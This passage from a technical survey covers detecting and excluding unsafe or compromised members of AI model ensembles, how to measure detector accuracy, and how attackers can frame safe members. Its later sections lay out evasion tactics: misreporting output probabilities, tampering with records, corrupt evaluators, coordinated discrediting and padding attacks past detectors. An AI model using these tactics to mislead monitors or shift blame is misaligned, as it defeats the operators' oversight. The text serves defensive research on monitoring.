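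*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses always-valid tests to detect when agents in a repeated game depart from an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. It multiplies the threshold by the number of hypotheses, which for ten members would mean a ratio of 200. It also offers a less strict rule that limits the expected share of flags that are false. In the rule's standard form, with ten members and a 5% limit, a single member would still need a ratio of 200, but two members could be flagged together at 100 each, or five at 40 each. This rule suits an operator who expects several unsafe members and can tolerate an occasional false flag.

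Always-valid tests also let an operator concentrate on suspicious cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops a version in which the tester can choose new cases based on earlier results and stop at any time.

A simpler monitor can be just as useful when labelled examples are available. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared always-valid monitors with a single threshold calibrated on such examples. Both checked each response as a model wrote it. On mathematics problems, the always-valid monitors caught more wrong answers, but the simple threshold raised alarms earlier. One of the always-valid monitors also exceeded its false alarm limit in some tests, probably because it had to estimate the probabilities from data. The signal being monitored mattered more than the choice of monitor. With a verifier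 trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs, but with a general safety classifier on a different dataset they caught less than 80%.

### What an exclusion does to the safety margin

Cui and colleagues justify exclusion by its effect on the safety margin, s − f, where s is the number of safe members and f the number of unsafe ones. Excluding an unsafe member raises the margin by one, and excluding a safe member lowers it by one. If a share P of exclusions are right, the average change is:

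P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1

Exclusion therefore helps on average only if precision exceeds 50%. At the roughly 90% precision that Cui and colleagues measured, each exclusion would add 0.8 on average.

But precision can't stay at 90%, because once no unsafe member remains, every exclusion is wrong. The table shows one round of testing in an ensemble with six safe members. The test flags 95% of unsafe members and 5% of safe ones, and the operator excludes every flagged member.

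| Unsafe members before the round | Unsafe members excluded (average) | Safe members excluded (average) | Share of exclusions that are right | Average change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 93% | +3.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 86% | +1.6 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 76% | +0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0% | −0.3 |

If the operator keeps repeating the test after removing the last unsafe member, ten more rounds will remove an average of 2.4 of the six safe members. An always-valid test avoids this steady loss because its 5% limit covers all the rounds together.

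Large ensembles with few unsafe members need more caution. With 19 safe members and one unsafe one, the test in the table flags an average of 0.95 safe members and 0.95 unsafe ones, so excluding every flagged member gains nothing. Dividing the 5% limit by 20 raises precision to about 95%, provided the operator collects enough verdicts to still catch 95% of unsafe members.

The average also gives every unit of margin equal weight, although losing one matters more when the safe majority is small. In an ensemble of three safe and two unsafe members, wrongly excluding a safe member leaves two against two, with no safe majority. With nine safe members and one unsafe one, the same mistake does little damage.

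The effect of a wrong exclusion also depends on whether the operator then adjusts s, the number of safe members the sampling algorithm assumes. Suppose six of ten members are safe and s is 6. F-RCS keeps s unchanged after an exclusion, so excluding one safe member leaves five where the risk bound assumes six. If the operator instead resets s to just above half of the remaining members, the assumption still holds after one wrong exclusion but fails after two.

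### Choosing a response

Exclusion is only one of several possible responses, and weaker evidence can justify a milder one.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block one answer | The output looks unsafe, whoever wrote it | The member can try again |
| Lower the member's weight | Evidence is weak but growing | An unsafe member keeps some influence |
| Exclude it from one kind of task | Failures cluster in one subject | A Byzantine member can attack elsewhere |
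| Exclude it altogether | Evidence is strong or the possible harm is severe | A mistake costs the ensemble a safe member |
| Repair it | The cause is a bad prompt, memory or tool | It fails if the model itself is unsafe |
| Readmit it after probation | The operator has found and fixed the cause | A Byzantine member can behave well until it returns |

*SIRF* (2026) describes a deployed content-control system that rechecks cases flagged by a simpler model and responds according to its confidence. It automatically escalates the clearest violations, about 10% of the flagged cases, releases those that are clearly harmless, and leaves the rest under the existing controls. An ensemble operator could similarly exclude members only on strong evidence and block individual answers while a test is undecided.

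Blocking an answer needs the least evidence because a mistake loses only that answer. With the evaluator from the first example, blocking every flagged output would stop 90% of unsafe outputs and lose 2% of safe ones. Lowering a member's weight is also easy to reverse, but it only works with methods that use weights, such as weighted voting.

Excluding a member only from certain kinds of task, as F-RCS does, keeps it available for work it does well. But, like keeping a separate reputation for each domain, it leaves less evidence for each decision. Ten members and ten kinds of task make 100 separate tests, so an always-valid test with a 5% limit would need a ratio of 2,000. Reaching that ratio takes four unsafe outputs close together on the same kind of task, and a member with a backdoor may never produce that many.

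Of these responses, only full exclusion stops a member from proposing outputs, suppressing good ones and influencing other agents. How much evidence it needs depends on the relative harm of keeping an unsafe member and losing a safe one. If keeping an unsafe member does four times as much harm, exclusion is worthwhile once the probability that the member is unsafe exceeds 20%.

Repairing a suspect can raise the safety margin more than excluding it. Turning an unsafe member into a safe one raises the margin by two, and repairing a member that was already safe leaves the margin unchanged. If 60% of suspects are unsafe, excluding one adds 0.2 to the margin on average, while a repair that works half the time adds 0.6. Restoring a clean prompt or memory is therefore a sensible first step for a compromised agent, as long as the operator blocks its outputs until the repair has been tested.

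Operators are most likely to be fooled when they readmit a member. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) shows that if an agent's recorded risk shrinks by a constant factor over time, the agent regains its permissions after a fixed period, so an attacker only has to wait. The paper recommends a record that doesn't decay. With such a record, a member excluded by Wald's test at a ratio of 1,000 would need 104 safe outputs in a row to be cleared, compared with 31 if the operator reset the ratio to 1.

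The operator can collect these verdicts without exposing users by giving the member real prompts and discarding its answers. Ideally, the member shouldn't be able to tell that it is on probation, but this is hard to ensure. Singh gave a language-model attacker only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was over. On average, the attacker put the probability that it was over at 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards. Probation is therefore reasonable after an unintentional fault, but a member suspected of deliberate sabotage should stay excluded even if its record on probation is perfect.

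## Measuring how accurate the identification is

Excluding members improves an ensemble only if most of the excluded members are unsafe, so an operator needs to know how accurate a detector is before acting on its results. Published scores are hard to use for this because researchers call different measures "accuracy". The score also depends on the test: a detector that is right four times out of five in a balanced test can be wrong about most of the members it flags when attacks are rare.

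### Six measures on one ensemble

Suppose a detector gives each of eight members a suspicion score, and the operator names every member that scores at least 0.6.

| Member | Suspicion score | Named as unsafe | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Yes | Unsafe |
| B | 0.70 | Yes | Safe |
| C | 0.50 | No | Unsafe |
| D | 0.40 | No | Safe |
| E | 0.30 | No | Unsafe |
| F | 0.20 | No | Safe |
| G | 0.10 | No | Safe |
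| H | 0.05 | No | Safe |

The six common measures give very different results for these eight members.

| Measure | Question it answers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | What share of the named members are unsafe? | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Recall | What share of the unsafe members did the operator name? | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| False positive rate | What share of the safe members did the operator name? | 1 of 5 | 20% |
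| F1 | How good are precision and recall together? | 2 × 0.5 × 0.33 / (0.5 + 0.33) | 40% |
| AUROC | How often does an unsafe member score higher than a safe one? | 12 of 15 pairs | 80% |
| Top-1 accuracy | Is the member with the highest score unsafe? | Yes, A is | 100% |

Precision matters most to an operator about to exclude the named members, while recall matters more for checking whether the remaining ensemble is safe. Here it isn't, because the unsafe members C and E are still in it. AUROC doesn't depend on the 0.6 threshold, so it measures how well the scores separate unsafe members from safe ones, but not the result of excluding members at that threshold.

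Top-1 accuracy is the same idea as agent-level accuracy for failed transcripts. It suits cases where one member must be responsible. If all eight members were safe, one would still score highest, and identifying it as unsafe would always be wrong.

Each result also needs a comparison with a rule that uses no evidence. A rule that names all eight members would have a precision of 37.5%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 55%, which is higher than the detector's 40%. The detector's plain accuracy, the share of members it labels correctly, is five out of eight, the same as that of a rule that names no members.

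### The test of the feedback algorithm

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports an average "accuracy" of around 90% for F-RCS, which flags as unsafe the member that gave an unsafe output the highest probability. As the paper defines it, this "accuracy" is precision.

Cui and colleagues used the simulation described earlier, in which the unsafe members are perturbed versions of the safe ones. The safe members were based on three Qwen models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which is trained to judge whether text is safe. The prompts came from HarmBench and AdvBench. They repeated the experiments 8,000 times and varied the number of members and sampling rounds. They also tested the algorithm with colluding members.

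A precision of 90% is well above chance, but chance is fairly high in this kind of test. If four of nine members are unsafe, picking one at random identifies an unsafe member 44% of the time. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

The safe rates given earlier for consensus sampling and RCS also need a baseline. The last column of the table gives this baseline, calculated for an operator who returns a randomly chosen member's answer and assuming nine members in the first and third rows.

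| Unsafe members | Consensus sampling | RCS | Random member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minority (four of nine) | 20.4% | 82.9% | 56% |
| Half | 15.8% | 81.5% | 50% |
| A colluding minority (four of nine) | 1.5% | 67.9% | 56% |

RCS still does well against this baseline when the unsafe members act separately, but it leads by only about 12 percentage points when they collude. The lead would be smaller if fewer than four in nine members of the simulated ensembles were unsafe.

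Cui and colleagues didn't want to rely on a model to judge the outputs, so for these rates they count every answer from a safe member as safe, even if it is harmful, and every answer from an unsafe member as unsafe.

This definition also makes the 90% hard to interpret. F-RCS assigns blame after an unsafe verdict, and the paper doesn't explain what triggered a verdict in the accuracy test. If the simulation used the same definition there, every output judged unsafe came from an unsafe member. Because the sampler draws each candidate from a known member, a rule that always blamed that member would have been right 100% of the time, compared with 90% for F-RCS. A test most needs to include the case where the source is a safe member that made a rare mistake, which can happen in real use.

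The measured accuracy also depends on how the unsafe members were built. If the perturbation made their probabilities more variable than the safe members', the largest of nine values would usually belong to an unsafe member, whatever the output contained. F-RCS would then be detecting noise that the researchers added, which a real attacker could avoid by choosing its probabilities more carefully.

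If the algorithm named a member in each of the 8,000 repetitions, the random error in the 90% figure is less than one percentage point. But the repetitions all drew on three models, two sets of harmful requests and one way of constructing unsafe members, so they provide little evidence about other attackers or ordinary prompts.

The paper reports neither recall nor the time needed to find all the unsafe members. F-RCS names one member per unsafe verdict, so after the first verdict it has found at most one of four unsafe members, a recall of 25%. Naming all four takes at least four verdicts. If one delivered output in 1,000 is unsafe and the evaluator catches every one, four verdicts take about 4,000 prompts on average, and users will have received at least four unsafe outputs by then. A test could measure this directly by counting prompts and harmful outputs until the last unsafe member is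 excluded.

### When unsafe members are rare

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of members that are unsafe before the test:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The table applies this to 1,000 members and a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| Base rate | Unsafe members named | Safe members named | Precision |
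|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. At a base rate of 1%, about 90% of ten-member ensembles contain no unsafe member, assuming that members are unsafe independently of each other. Most false identifications therefore happen in those ensembles.

A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of F-RCS's precision in other ensembles. With four unsafe members out of nine, a precision of 90% means that each unsafe member is about 11 times as likely to be blamed as each safe one. If that ratio stayed the same, precision would be 56% with one unsafe member out of ten and 10% with one out of a hundred. The ratio may well change, since an unsafe output is itself some evidence that an unsafe member is present, but there is no reason to expect precision to stay at 90%.

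Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect on detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. On AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, a simple statistical model of which tools the agent used and how had an AUROC of 0.879. About half of the test set was attacks, and at that rate the detector's recall of 77% and false positive rate of 19% imply a precision of 80%. If attackers had hijacked only 2% of sessions, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each real one.

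The kind of harmless cases in the test matters as much as their number. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of a group designed to be difficult. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. For an ensemble, the difficult cases would be safe models with an unusual style, specialist knowledge or a subject they handle poorly, and a test without any of them will overstate precision.

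Tests rarely use realistic base rates. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied this share. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) shows how base rates affect the precision of language models that judge whether another model has hidden intentions. GPT-4.1's precision was high when such intentions were common but fell sharply when they appeared in 5% of cases.

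A simple remedy is to report precision at a stated base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict unethical behavior, reports precision at a base rate of 8%, its estimate of the share of malicious queries in real use. The paper describes this as only a proxy for how often models misbehave. At that rate, the detector in the table above would have a precision of 44%.

Readers who know the recall and the false positive rate can calculate what share of flags would be correct at any base rate. But *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that most evaluations of agent security leave out the false positive rate. Its example is a defense that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate behavior. At a base rate of 10%, only 21% of its flags would be correct.

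### From flagged messages to named members

Many detectors score individual messages, but an operator has to decide which members of the ensemble to exclude. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes monitoring agents that read a shared conversation and report suspicious messages to a coordinator, which can quarantine the sender. Gosmar and Dahl tested the monitoring on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of which were attacks, including prompt injections, attempts to steal data and false statements. Many of the harmless messages were deliberately tricky, such as those that quoted an attack to discuss it.

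The table compares four text-matching rules with two small language models that read each message. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Inspector | Attacks flagged (of 500) | Harmless messages flagged (of 500) | F1 in the test | F1 if 1% of messages were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rules | 130 | 50 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 419 | 57 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 | 11 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

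Gemma is clearly the better inspector in the test, but Qwen3 would have the higher F1 if attacks were rare, because it raises far fewer false alarms.

These scores are for individual messages and can't be read as scores for members. Gemma flagged 11.4% of harmless messages. If its errors were independent, a safe agent that sent 20 messages would have a 91% chance of at least one flag, so quarantining every agent with a flagged message would soon empty the ensemble. Counting flags works better against an agent that attacks constantly. But an agent that attacks once in 20 messages would average 3.0 flags, compared with 2.3 for a safe agent, and that difference is too small to act on.

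The same flags can produce different scores depending on whether results are counted by message or by conversation. Gosmar and Dahl ran the text-matching rules and a check for suspicious patterns of behavior on 100 longer conversations, half of them hostile. They counted the results both ways, treating a conversation as flagged if at least one of its messages was flagged.

| Unit | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
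|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 100% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Message | 43% | 39% | 23% | 0.41 |

Neither row measures whether the system would quarantine the right agent. In ten of the hostile conversations the attack switched between senders, so even if the system flagged the conversation correctly, the operator might not know which sender to exclude.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 security tests of multi-agent systems and found 13 that calculate an attack success rate. Some of these rates count agents and others count messages or whole runs, so 60% in one study can't be compared with 60% in another. Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 tests, so those tests can't measure how long a detector takes to find an unsafe member that joins later.

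### What counts as unsafe

A test also needs a rule for which members count as unsafe. Members can be labeled by identity, so that a compromised agent is always unsafe, or by their conduct on each task. Suppose an unsafe member misbehaves on 5% of tasks, and a detector flags it on exactly those tasks. The detector's recall is 100% if labels are based on conduct, but 5% if they are based on identity and each task counts separately, because every task where the member behaved well then counts as a miss.

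Identity is the better label for deciding whether to exclude a member, provided the test uses each member's whole record, while conduct is better for deciding whether to block an answer. Cui and colleagues labeled members by identity, while Gosmar and Dahl labeled messages by their content.

Measured accuracy also depends on how failed attacks are counted. Abbasi and colleagues also tested their detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, and counted a run as compromised only if the attacker reached its goal. Nearly 5,000 other runs contained an attack that failed. When they left these out, the detector described above had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than chance. When they counted the failed attacks as harmless, its AUROC rose to 0.63, but only because the detector happened to give failed attacks even lower scores than ordinary runs.

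Some studies exclude suspected members but measure only whether the ensemble's answers recover. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) usually combined five normal models with one malicious model. In one of their defenses, an outside supervisor scores each model's first answer and disables the models with the lowest scores. Across their defenses, the ensembles regained 95.31% of their original performance on average. That is good evidence that the defenses are useful, but it doesn't show that they disabled the malicious model.

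Two results from the same study show how much recovery can differ from identification. In one debate test on school mathematics, the group scored slightly higher with the malicious model than without it (65.9% against 65.3%), so there was no loss to recover. In a programming test where models gave each other feedback, the malicious model reduced the score from 64.3% to 56.4%, and the supervisor then raised it to 87.9%. A score so far above the original suggests that the supervisor also removed weak answers from normal models. Removing those answers helps the ensemble on that task, but an operator who treated each removal as evidence of malice would wrongly identify normal models as malicious.

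### Thresholds and unfamiliar attacks

Qwen3's low F1 in the Sentinel test came mostly from its threshold, because it gave many attacks risk scores just below the default. Gosmar and Dahl checked this by choosing the threshold with the highest F1 on one half of the conversations and applying it to the other half. On this second half, calibration raised Qwen3's F1 from 0.56 to 0.80 and its recall from 40% to 69%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 1.6% to 4.1%. Gemma's F1 hardly changed, going from 0.88 to 0.89.

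The 0.80 is a fair estimate for similar messages, because the second half was not used to choose the threshold. A researcher who picks the best threshold on the test data will usually report a score that others can't reproduce on new data. The high F1 scores of AcMAS also depend on a threshold chosen with labeled attacks.

Even a properly calibrated threshold suits only the base rate it was chosen for. If 1% of messages were attacks, the same calibration would lower Qwen3's F1 from about 0.26 to 0.24, so the gain would disappear. These figures rest on only four and ten false positives, so the small drop may be due to chance. An operator who expects few attacks should choose the threshold based on estimated F1 or precision at that lower rate.

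Thresholds also fail when the work changes. Abbasi and colleagues left one kind of work, such as banking or coding, and all its tools out of the training data. The false positive rate of their simple detector rose from 12–32% to 50–72%, depending on the kind of work.

A detector may also have learned to recognize only one type of attack. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its detector with G-Safeguard at finding agents with false memories. The table gives the average AUROC over four kinds of network.

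| Detector | G-Safeguard trained on labeled attack data | G-Safeguard trained only on prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 95% | 61% |
| BlindGuard | 75% | 76% |

BlindGuard was trained without any attacks, so its two results differ only by random variation between runs. G-Safeguard was far better on attacks included in its training and clearly worse on one that was not.

Each detector always named three agents, as in the other tests of these detectors. Three was the true number of attackers, so precision and recall were equal. If the published scores are based on those three names among eight agents, G-Safeguard's precision fell from about 94% to 51%, and random choice would score 37.5% on average.

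The drop can be even larger between benchmarks. A detector based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested it on AgentDojo, but 0.52 when they trained it on AgentDrift instead. The high score probably came from repeated wording. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the compromised AgentDojo runs and in none of the harmless ones, so searching for those phrases worked as well as the trained detector.

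AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, performed much better. It had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. However, at a 2% attack rate, its precision would be only 10% with Llama 3.3 70B as the language model and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, the Claude version's precision would be 5%.

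All of these attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker may learn what the detector measures. *A Systematic Survey* notes that defenses usually do worse once attackers can query the system and adjust. Abbasi and colleagues tested one such change by adding 1,200 characters of padding to the text that carried each attack. The recall of their simple detector fell from 77% to 3%, because it had learned to associate short tool outputs with attacks. They didn't check whether the padded attacks would still fool an agent. Even so, an evaluation without this kind of test may be measuring how well a detector recognizes the attack writers' habits, such as keeping the text short.

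### How many cases are enough

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a detector flags 30 members as unsafe and 27 of them are, its precision is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 97%. At the lower end, about a quarter of the excluded members would be safe.

Even a perfect test score leaves uncertainty about true accuracy. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a language-model judge sorted 78 malicious and 22 harmless add-ons for AI agents without a mistake. *SkillVetBench* notes that 100 labeled examples are too few to prove the judge is perfect. With no false alarms in 22 harmless cases, the true false positive rate could be as high as 15%. If 10% of add-ons were malicious, precision could then be as low as 43%, even with perfect recall. The number of harmless cases therefore limits how well a test can measure precision when attacks are rare, and researchers often include too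 few.

The cases also have to be independent. Ten thousand messages from the same nine agents are still a sample of only nine agents. Gosmar and Dahl addressed a milder version of this problem by calculating their intervals from resampled conversations instead of single messages. For identification, researchers should resample whole ensembles and preferably use several separately built attackers. Otherwise, a detector that has learned one attacker's quirks will appear to have a very high score, measured very precisely.

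The labels also need checking. In the Sentinel test, two people independently labeled 100 of the messages as attacks or harmless and agreed on 97. An error rate of a few percent has little effect on the measured accuracy when half the cases are attacks, but when only 1% are attacks, safe cases mislabeled as attacks can outnumber the real attacks, just as an evaluator's false alarms can.

### What a report of accuracy should state

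Abbasi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the base rate, the mix of harmless cases and the source of the threshold. For members of an ensemble, a report of identification accuracy should state:

- whether it counts members, messages, conversations or rounds, and how many flags it takes to name a member
- whether "unsafe" refers to a member's identity, its conduct on the task or a successful attack, and how often people agree on the labels
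- precision, recall and false positive rate, with the counts behind them, and AUROC if the detector gives scores
- the share of unsafe members in the test, the precision at lower shares such as 10% and 1%, and the number of false identifications when every member is safe
- the false positive rate for difficult safe members, such as specialists and models with an unusual style
- the scores of simple rules, such as blaming a random member, blaming the source of the output or naming everyone
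- the number of prompts, verdicts and delivered unsafe outputs before the detector names each unsafe member
- how the researchers chose the threshold, and whether the detector knew how many members were unsafe
- which attacks, models and tasks were absent from training, and whether the attacker could adapt to the detector
- the number of independently built ensembles and attackers, with a 95% interval for each main result

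## How an attacker can get a safe model blamed

An attacker who controls part of an ensemble has a reason to get safe members excluded, because each exclusion brings the unsafe members closer to a majority. Suppose an ensemble has five safe and four unsafe members, and the unsafe ones put all their probability on one harmful answer that no safe member would give. The table shows the effect of wrongly excluding safe members if s, the number of members the operator assumes to be safe, stays at 5.

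| Safe members wrongly excluded | Safe against unsafe | Majority vote | Chance that consensus sampling accepts the harmful answer when it comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 4 | Safe answer wins | 0% |
| One | 4 to 4 | Tie | 40% |
| Two | 3 to 4 | Harmful answer wins | 70% |

Taking over a safe member reduces the safety margin by two, and getting it excluded reduces the margin by one. Getting two safe members excluded through false accusations therefore reduces the margin as much as compromising one more model, and the attacker needs no access to the accused members.

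### Lying about probabilities

In the earlier worked example, the five members reported probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.015, 0.30 and 0.25 for an unsafe output. F-RCS blames the fourth member, which is unsafe, because it reported the highest probability. If the last two members report 0.001 instead, the first member's 0.02 is the highest, so F-RCS blames the first member, which is safe.

The lie also makes the harmful response more likely to reach the user. The fourth member still writes it 30% of the time, but the acceptance test uses the reported 0.001. The table assumes s = 3, as before.

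| | Truthful reports | Last two members report 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Member blamed | Fourth (unsafe) | First (safe) |
| Apparent chance that the first member wrote the response | 3% | 43% |
| Chance of acceptance when the response comes up | 13% | 43% |
| Chance that a single round delivers it | 1.5% | 5.1% |

With truthful reports, the chance per draw of blaming a safe member for an unsafe output can't exceed that member's own risk. If this response is the only unsafe one the first member ever gives, its risk is 2%, yet it is now blamed in 5.1% of rounds. The attackers can also choose which safe member is blamed. To get a medical model blamed, they could write a dangerous dosage in the style of a textbook, because that model would assign the text a higher probability than the other safe members would.

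Checking that a member's probabilities sum to one doesn't detect the false report, because the member can move the missing probability to other responses. The simulations behind the 90% precision of F-RCS don't seem to cover this attack. In the published algorithm, RCS draws candidates from the same distributions it uses to score them, whereas these attackers generate responses from one distribution and report another.

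An operator can sometimes detect false reports by checking the responses each member wrote. For each response, the operator divides a trusted comparison model's probability by the probability the response's author reported. If the author reports truthfully, this ratio averages at most one. If the comparison model gives a harmful response a probability of 0.015 and its author reports 0.001, the ratio is 15. Two such ratios multiply to 225, well above the threshold of 20 for an always-valid test. The check works best for short answers, because two models' accurately reported probabilities for a long text can differ by far more than a factor of 300, which would hide a false report.

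### Forged, altered and disputed reports

A verdict may arrive months after the output, which gives an attacker time to tamper with the records. If the fourth member can change its stored report from 0.30 to 0.001, or convince the operator that the 0.30 came from another member, the blame again falls on the first member. Sending a high probability under the first member's name has the same effect. F-RCS assumes that none of this can happen. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* suggests blockchains as one way to prevent such tampering but doesn't give a design.

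*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) builds a record of this kind for groups of robots and language-model agents. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. At regular intervals, the system publishes a single hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered a recorded message. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, their attribution method blamed an innocent agent in all 450 trials. With signatures, the forgeries had no effect, because the method discards entries that fail verification.

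Deleting messages is harder to prevent, but the record shows that a message is missing and who wrote it. In 450 deletion tests, the method reported a wider range of possible responsibility, and the true value was always within that range.

A signature proves who made a report, but the report can still be false. *When Latent Agents Lie* tested a similar check, a keyed hash, on the internal states that agents send each other. The check accepted all 774 honest states and rejected all 295 altered ones, but a compromised sender can attach a valid hash to a malicious state. A keyed hash is also poor evidence in a dispute, because the sender and receiver share the key and either could have produced the hash. Only the sender can produce a public-key signature, unless someone steals its private key.

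Another option is to require a commitment, where each member first sends a hash of its report combined with a random number, and reveals the report only after everyone has sent a hash. This stops a member from seeing the others' reports and then choosing a figure just below the highest. But it does little against the attack above, because reporting 0.001 works even if the attacker doesn't know what the others reported.

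### Recomputing the probabilities

The only direct way to check a reported probability is to run the model again on the same text. This requires the model's weights, so it suits ensembles of open models or models the operator hosts. F-RCS uses the reports for blame only after an unsafe verdict, so checking blame takes little compute. If one delivered output in 1,000 gets such a verdict, an ensemble of nine needs nine recomputations per 1,000 prompts. In the example, recomputing would give 0.30 where the fourth member signed 0.001, which would expose its attempt to frame the first member. But the harmful response would already have reached the user. Preventing that requires recomputing the probabilities of every candidate before the acceptance test.

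The two figures will rarely match exactly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that providers batch requests, so other users' requests can affect the arithmetic, and that repeated requests may run on different hardware. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures token probabilities directly because they can shift between runs without changing the output text.

The operator therefore has to accept small differences, which an attacker can combine into a large error. Suppose the operator accepts any difference of up to 2% per token. A member that understates each of 300 tokens by 2% lowers the probability of the whole response by a factor of about 430, enough to turn 0.30 into less than 0.001. Honest errors that are independent and typically 2% per token partly cancel, so the probability of the whole response is usually wrong by a factor of only about 1.4. The operator should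 therefore check the probability of the whole response as well as those of the individual tokens.

Two auditing methods deal with this noise. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far a run is from an ideal run with full numerical precision. Rounding errors should produce a stable, predictable spread of distances, and swapping in another model should produce clearly larger distances. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's output with the predictions of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, it could tell almost perfectly whether a provider had reduced the model's weights to 4-bit precision (AUROC above 0.999). In an ensemble, *DiFR* could catch a member that responds with a different model from the one it registered.

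None of these checks shows that the registered model is safe. An attacker can register a model with a backdoor in its weights, report all its probabilities truthfully, and pass every check. But the attacker then can't shift blame to a safe model by misreporting them, so the limit on false blame applies again.

### Corrupt evaluators

An attacker who controls an evaluator can get a safe model blamed without an unsafe output. The attacker can wait for a harmless response to which the target gave the highest probability and have the evaluator label it unsafe. F-RCS may exclude the target after that one label.

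*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* simulated dishonest evaluators in a network that pays models according to their scores. The system drew three of five evaluators at random for each output. The table shows how the models' average payment changed when 80% of the evaluators were malicious, under three ways of combining the scores.

| Attack | What the malicious evaluators do | Mean | Median | Mean weighted by trust |
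|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Add random errors | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Intermittent | Occasionally move a score sharply up or down | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Sabotage | Lower every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Boosting | Raise every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The median helped against the two attacks that did little harm but made the two serious ones worse. With four malicious evaluators out of five, every panel of three contains at least two malicious evaluators. When they all push scores in the same direction, this usually moves the median that way too. The study also tested a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores, but with three scores this is the same as the median.

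Drawing small panels also makes the median easier to manipulate, even when most evaluators are honest. If two of five evaluators are malicious, both are on 30% of the panels of three, where they can set the median by giving the same score. Using all five evaluators every time would avoid this.

Trust weights made almost no difference. An evaluator lost trust only if its score was more than half the scale away from the combined score. Without attacks, the average distance was between 9% and 21% of the scale, so nearly every evaluator gained trust. When malicious evaluators dominate the combined score, such a rule can even penalize honest evaluators for disagreeing with that score. An honest evaluator can also be harmful. On question answering, one of the five gave higher scores to worse answers, and its scores had a correlation of −0.64 with measured quality.

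These attacks changed the scores of all models alike, but an attacker who wants to frame one member would lower only that member's scores. Suppose a single randomly chosen evaluator judges each output, and one evaluator in five always gives the target a bad verdict. A safe member that would otherwise get good verdicts 95% of the time gets them only 76% of the time, while the other members' records look normal. A test should therefore include targeted sabotage and count how often the victim gets excluded. The operator can defend against this sabotage by counting a verdict only if it comes with evidence that others can check, such as a working exploit for an alleged security hole.

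### Making a safe member look like the outlier

Unsafe members can also agree in advance on a wrong answer to make safe members look unusual. Suppose the four unsafe members in the ensemble of nine give the same wrong answer, while the five safe members split three to two between two acceptable answers. Each unsafe member then agrees with three others, and each safe member agrees with only one or two. An operator who excludes the member that agrees least with the rest will remove a safe one.

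When agents discuss a task, attackers can also discredit a target directly. Tao and colleagues tested this with groups of five agents, two of which criticized the same target whether it was right or wrong. Depending on the model, these groups reached the wrong answer in 43% to 51% of cases, compared with 27% to 47% when the two attackers worked separately.

GroupGuard, a detector by Tao and colleagues, looks for an agent that suddenly loses support and gets much more criticism than average, mostly from a few others. It treats this agent as the victim and flags its critics as suspects. Safe agents who correct a false claim can produce the same pattern, so an attacker could make an obvious mistake and wait for them to object. Whether they were blamed would then depend on how they answered GroupGuard's planted questions. Tao and colleagues didn't test this attack.

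Detectors that read internal states have a similar weakness. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, attackers optimized a malicious specialist's state to evade a detector trained to remove suspicious specialists. The detector removed none of the 65 malicious specialists, so every specialist it removed was honest. The group answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 10.8% when the researchers removed the same number of specialists at random.

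### Making a safe agent the real cause of a failure

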